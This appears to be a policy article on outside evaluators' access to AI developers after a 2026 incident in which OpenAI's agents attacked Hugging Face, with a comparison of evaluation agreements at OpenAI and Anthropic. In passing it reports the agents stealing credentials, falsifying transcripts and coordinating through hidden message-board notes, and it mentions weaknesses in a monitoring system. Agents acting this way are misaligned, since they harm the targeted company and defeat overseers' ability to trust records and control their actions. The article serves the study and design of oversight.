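President Trump prefers to let the companies "self-police", and in September the leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. Critics sometimes underrate this position. Nearly everything the public knows about why the agents acted as they did came from voluntary work. OpenAI let in outside researchers eight days after its first statement, while the subpoenas had produced no public findings by December. OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, according to Information Age, and no government agency could easily have matched that.

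Trump also regards AI as vital to American interests, and a heavy investigation could slow American developers while foreign ones continued. Some in the industry think the law already gives companies enough reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown but argued that developers face enormous liability if their models cause damage, according to Tom's Hardware. Hawley wants developers to have much the same incentive but doesn't trust existing law to provide it.

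But OpenAI began its large search only after one of its agents' victims had gone public, and the company still waited weeks to tell Australia. Voluntary inquiries also leave out what a company would rather not discuss, which in OpenAI's case included its staff's decisions. Krishnan reports that Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, objected at Hawley's hearing that companies that call themselves "morally bound" can simply stop being so.

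OpenAI's experience gives some support to binding rules. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company had been trying to invent a standard for its voluntary disclosures and should have consulted more people about it. He said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations", according to KBC. Supporting a duty to report falls well short of accepting an investigator with subpoena power.

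## Access agreed before an incident

American law does not yet require AI developers to give outside researchers access after an incident, so researchers can see only what the company agrees to show them. A company that starts negotiating after a break-in has reason to offer little, because it already expects lawsuits and official inquiries and the staff who understand its records are busy dealing with the damage.

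On 28 July 2026, METR published its proposal for investigating security incidents caused by AI agents, according to *Updates*, its list of posts. The next day, its researchers accepted much narrower terms at OpenAI than those in the proposal.

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research began a routine three-week pilot review of the company's AI monitoring system. The three organisations had presumably arranged it beforehand. The researchers could consult OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found weaknesses in the monitoring, which OpenAI says it has patched.

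The incident researchers came from the same two nonprofits and started eight days later, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. For about two weeks, OpenAI gave outsiders wider access for a routine exercise than for research into the incident. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since agents had just stolen credentials from its systems and the two jobs needed different records. Still, the comparison suggests that access is easier to get before a crisis than during one.

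Outsiders could publish less about the pilot than about the incident. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the pilot but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The incident researchers published a long report and could warn readers about important redactions. A company under suspicion needs an outsider's credibility, which gives the outsider some bargaining power. Settling terms in advance is therefore not enough if those terms let the company withhold the results.

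### The arrangements of 2026

After the summer's incidents, both companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. The table compares the main arrangements. METR says its donors pay for its work.

| Arrangement | Dates (2026) | Outsiders | Systems and staff open to them | Who pays | What the company can redact | Can they disclose redactions? |
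|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot (METR, Redwood) | 21 July–11 August | Two | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | METR's donors; Redwood not stated | Sensitive information; public summary only | No |
| METR's study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 12 August–29 October | Not stated | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models; staff interviews | METR's donors | Commercially sensitive evidence, among other things | Yes, in general terms |
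| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Announced 15 October | Six | Much the same systems as Anthropic's risk staff; conversations with employees | METR's donors | Narrow categories set in advance | Yes, and whether they were justified |
| Accenture as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Announced in September | Not stated | Less than METR | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed in November; four months | Six | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Not stated | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
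| METR at OpenAI | Agreed in November | Not stated | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR's donors | Confidential information | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed in November; six weeks | Not stated | Selected models, alignment tests and their results; approved staff | Not stated | Confidential information; no public results on internal-only models | Not stated |
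| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed in November | Not stated | The internal workings of models in training | Not stated | Confidential information | Not stated |

Anthropic's agreement with METR grants the most access of these. The six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees can speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

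METR is the only evaluator with this top tier of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Organisations in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier for now and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

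These terms are a real improvement on METR's earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review, agreed under the earlier terms, of another part of the same risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, not the records behind it.

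METR's embedded team still cannot see customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged material. The last exclusion could become a serious problem after an incident. Privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and outside experts helped OpenAI's lawyers with the Hugging Face investigation. If Anthropic organised an investigation in the same way, much of its analysis could be closed to METR. Privilege does not normally cover the underlying logs and transcripts, so an access agreement should state that these stay open even when lawyers are involved in the investigation.

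OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

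### Publishing conclusions or publishing evidence

On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. In a proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models, quoted by Mother Jones, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work at the company will be narrower than this proposal.

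Access of that kind lets an evaluator reach a well-founded conclusion, but the public may still have to take the conclusion on trust. For example, METR studied Anthropic's research and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, that AI was probably responsible for much of the speedup, and that nothing obvious would slow it within a year. METR supported this in its full report of about 100 pages with internal test scores and an analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic heavily redacted the report, including the bottleneck analysis.

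Losing that part was unfortunate because METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed during the assessment and that it might be missing some. An outside expert who could see the analysis might have found a bottleneck that METR missed, or concluded that it had missed none. Without the analysis, readers can only decide how much they trust METR.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on safety as well as commercial grounds in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that helping others go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is a good one for this study, because evidence about what speeds up research is close to instructions for doing so. It would apply much less to an incident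 inquiry, where the disputed evidence may be the time of an alert or an engineer's reply to it.

Publishing conclusions alone still has some value. For example, METR was free to state that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the work had accelerated.

METR's Ajeya Cotra makes the case for going further, in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence:

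1. Competing developers can learn from one another's safety work. They find it hard to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly rely on what others publish.
2. Scientists who don't work for a developer can take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but have less to gain from moving fast.
3. Readers can judge the evaluator. If all it publishes is a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

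Cotra concedes that METR did not share its prompts or code for the Hugging Face investigation. She also doubts that "verifying" companies' safety claims should be the main aim yet, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. In contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

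A developer can reasonably list in advance the records needed to check a claim, but someone trying to find out why agents attacked a company doesn't know beforehand which records will matter. The researchers at OpenAI discovered the falsified transcripts and how the agents organised themselves only when they received a broader set of data. An agreement for incidents should therefore cover whole categories of records, such as all transcripts and alerts from a given period, and let the investigator decide which hypotheses to pursue.

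### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Anthropic says evaluators need independence as well as expertise, access and the freedom to publish. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, has commercial ties to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

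Accenture profits from its partnership with Anthropic, so it could lose business if it published a damaging report on Claude, even though it is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Similarly, companies pay their own financial auditors, but American law stops those auditors from selling them many other services. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access or reporting, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

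Among OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire raises the most questions about independence. Thezvi thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing to sell is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models, which is useful but not much like an audit.

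METR refuses company money, but it isn't fully independent because it still needs developers to give it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, about a pilot with four developers, METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them and calls for clearer standards on what evaluators and the public should learn. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that any company could have left the process silently. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and the institute has said it wants METR to review the institute's own incident. METR should at least disclose the size of that funding in any such review.

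The sharpest dispute has been over who can be interviewed. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom the company has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to these limits because employees help investigators find blind spots. She also noted that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

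Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a colleague had wanted to stop the run in June. Without the messages, Apollo might be unable to establish this independently, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

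OpenAI notes that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no common standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The confirmation rule may also keep a casual remark from being presented as the company's position. OpenAI probably has legal worries too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company around the time of the announcement and cited 80 incidents. Anything an assessor published about staff decisions might help the state's case.

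None of this matches the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and wondering why they needed to after such a public commitment. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them on this point. Investigators can rely on having access to particular records and people only if a signed agreement provides for it.

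The developers' other main fear is that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. This is reasonable, because METR has worked inside several rival companies and had security incidents of its own in 2026. In the pilot, OpenAI reduced the risk by accompanying the researchers and having them work on company devices that never left the premises. Precautions like these protect secrets without limiting what investigators can examine. But Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had also sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, although a source said that Anthropic had since become more open.

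Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access, but a bank can't choose or remove its examiners. Bank examiners can also get a problem fixed without telling the public, because their agency can order the bank to act. METR can't give such orders, so it depends much more on being able to publish.

### What the White House accord adds

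Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders study, what those outsiders see and what reaches the public.

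The pledge is also loose enough to cover very different arrangements. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, and thezvi thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls well short of Altman's promise. Accenture's paid work and METR's unpaid work at Anthropic presumably count as well. The accord would be more informative if each company had to state how thorough its outside assessments were. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for this purpose, from audits limited to a set period up to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots seem to belong near the lower end, since those of known length last six weeks or four months.

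### Terms that would have helped in July

Direct access to OpenAI's records would have made the biggest difference to the Hugging Face investigation. If investigators could have searched the records themselves, on company machines and under supervision, they might have seen transcripts in the first few days that they received only on their third visit. They would also have had more time to check their AI readers' output.

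The second most useful term would have been access to staff messages and private interviews about particular decisions, starting with the decision to let the run continue after the alert on 27 June. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to this. OpenAI's November terms would not have provided it, because they exclude Slack and restrict conversations. The November terms might even have been a step backwards for an incident inquiry, because they include a rule about confirming what employees tell researchers, and the published terms for the August researchers show no comparable rule.

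Investigators also needed to run the research model. OpenAI's November agreement with METR lets METR use saved models from the selected training run, so the company evidently accepts that outsiders can work with some models the public can't use. An agreement in July could have required OpenAI to keep the research model in a secure setting where investigators could replay the attack.

If OpenAI had agreed to admit investigators within 48 hours of linking its agents to a break-in, they could have started on 22 July instead of 29 July. The extra week would have helped, but the investigators lost more time to incomplete data.

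Evaluators already working inside OpenAI might have raised the alarm before the attack. Agents left the first notes on the message board during training runs in May, and METR will now search the transcripts of such a run for misbehaviour. With that access in May, it could have found the notes if it was searching the right run. But some OpenAI staff had seen the message board by late May and nothing came of it. An outside researcher would also have needed the right to take a concern to senior managers or the board of directors, and to publish if they ignored it.

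Developers could also require every company that hosts their tests, such as Irregular, to give the same investigators access to its network settings, logs and staff.

Any of these terms would also require enough investigators to use them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. It now has six people embedded at Anthropic, an incident inquiry there and an assessment to do at OpenAI. If another developer had a serious incident this winter, METR might have to take people off one of those jobs to investigate it.
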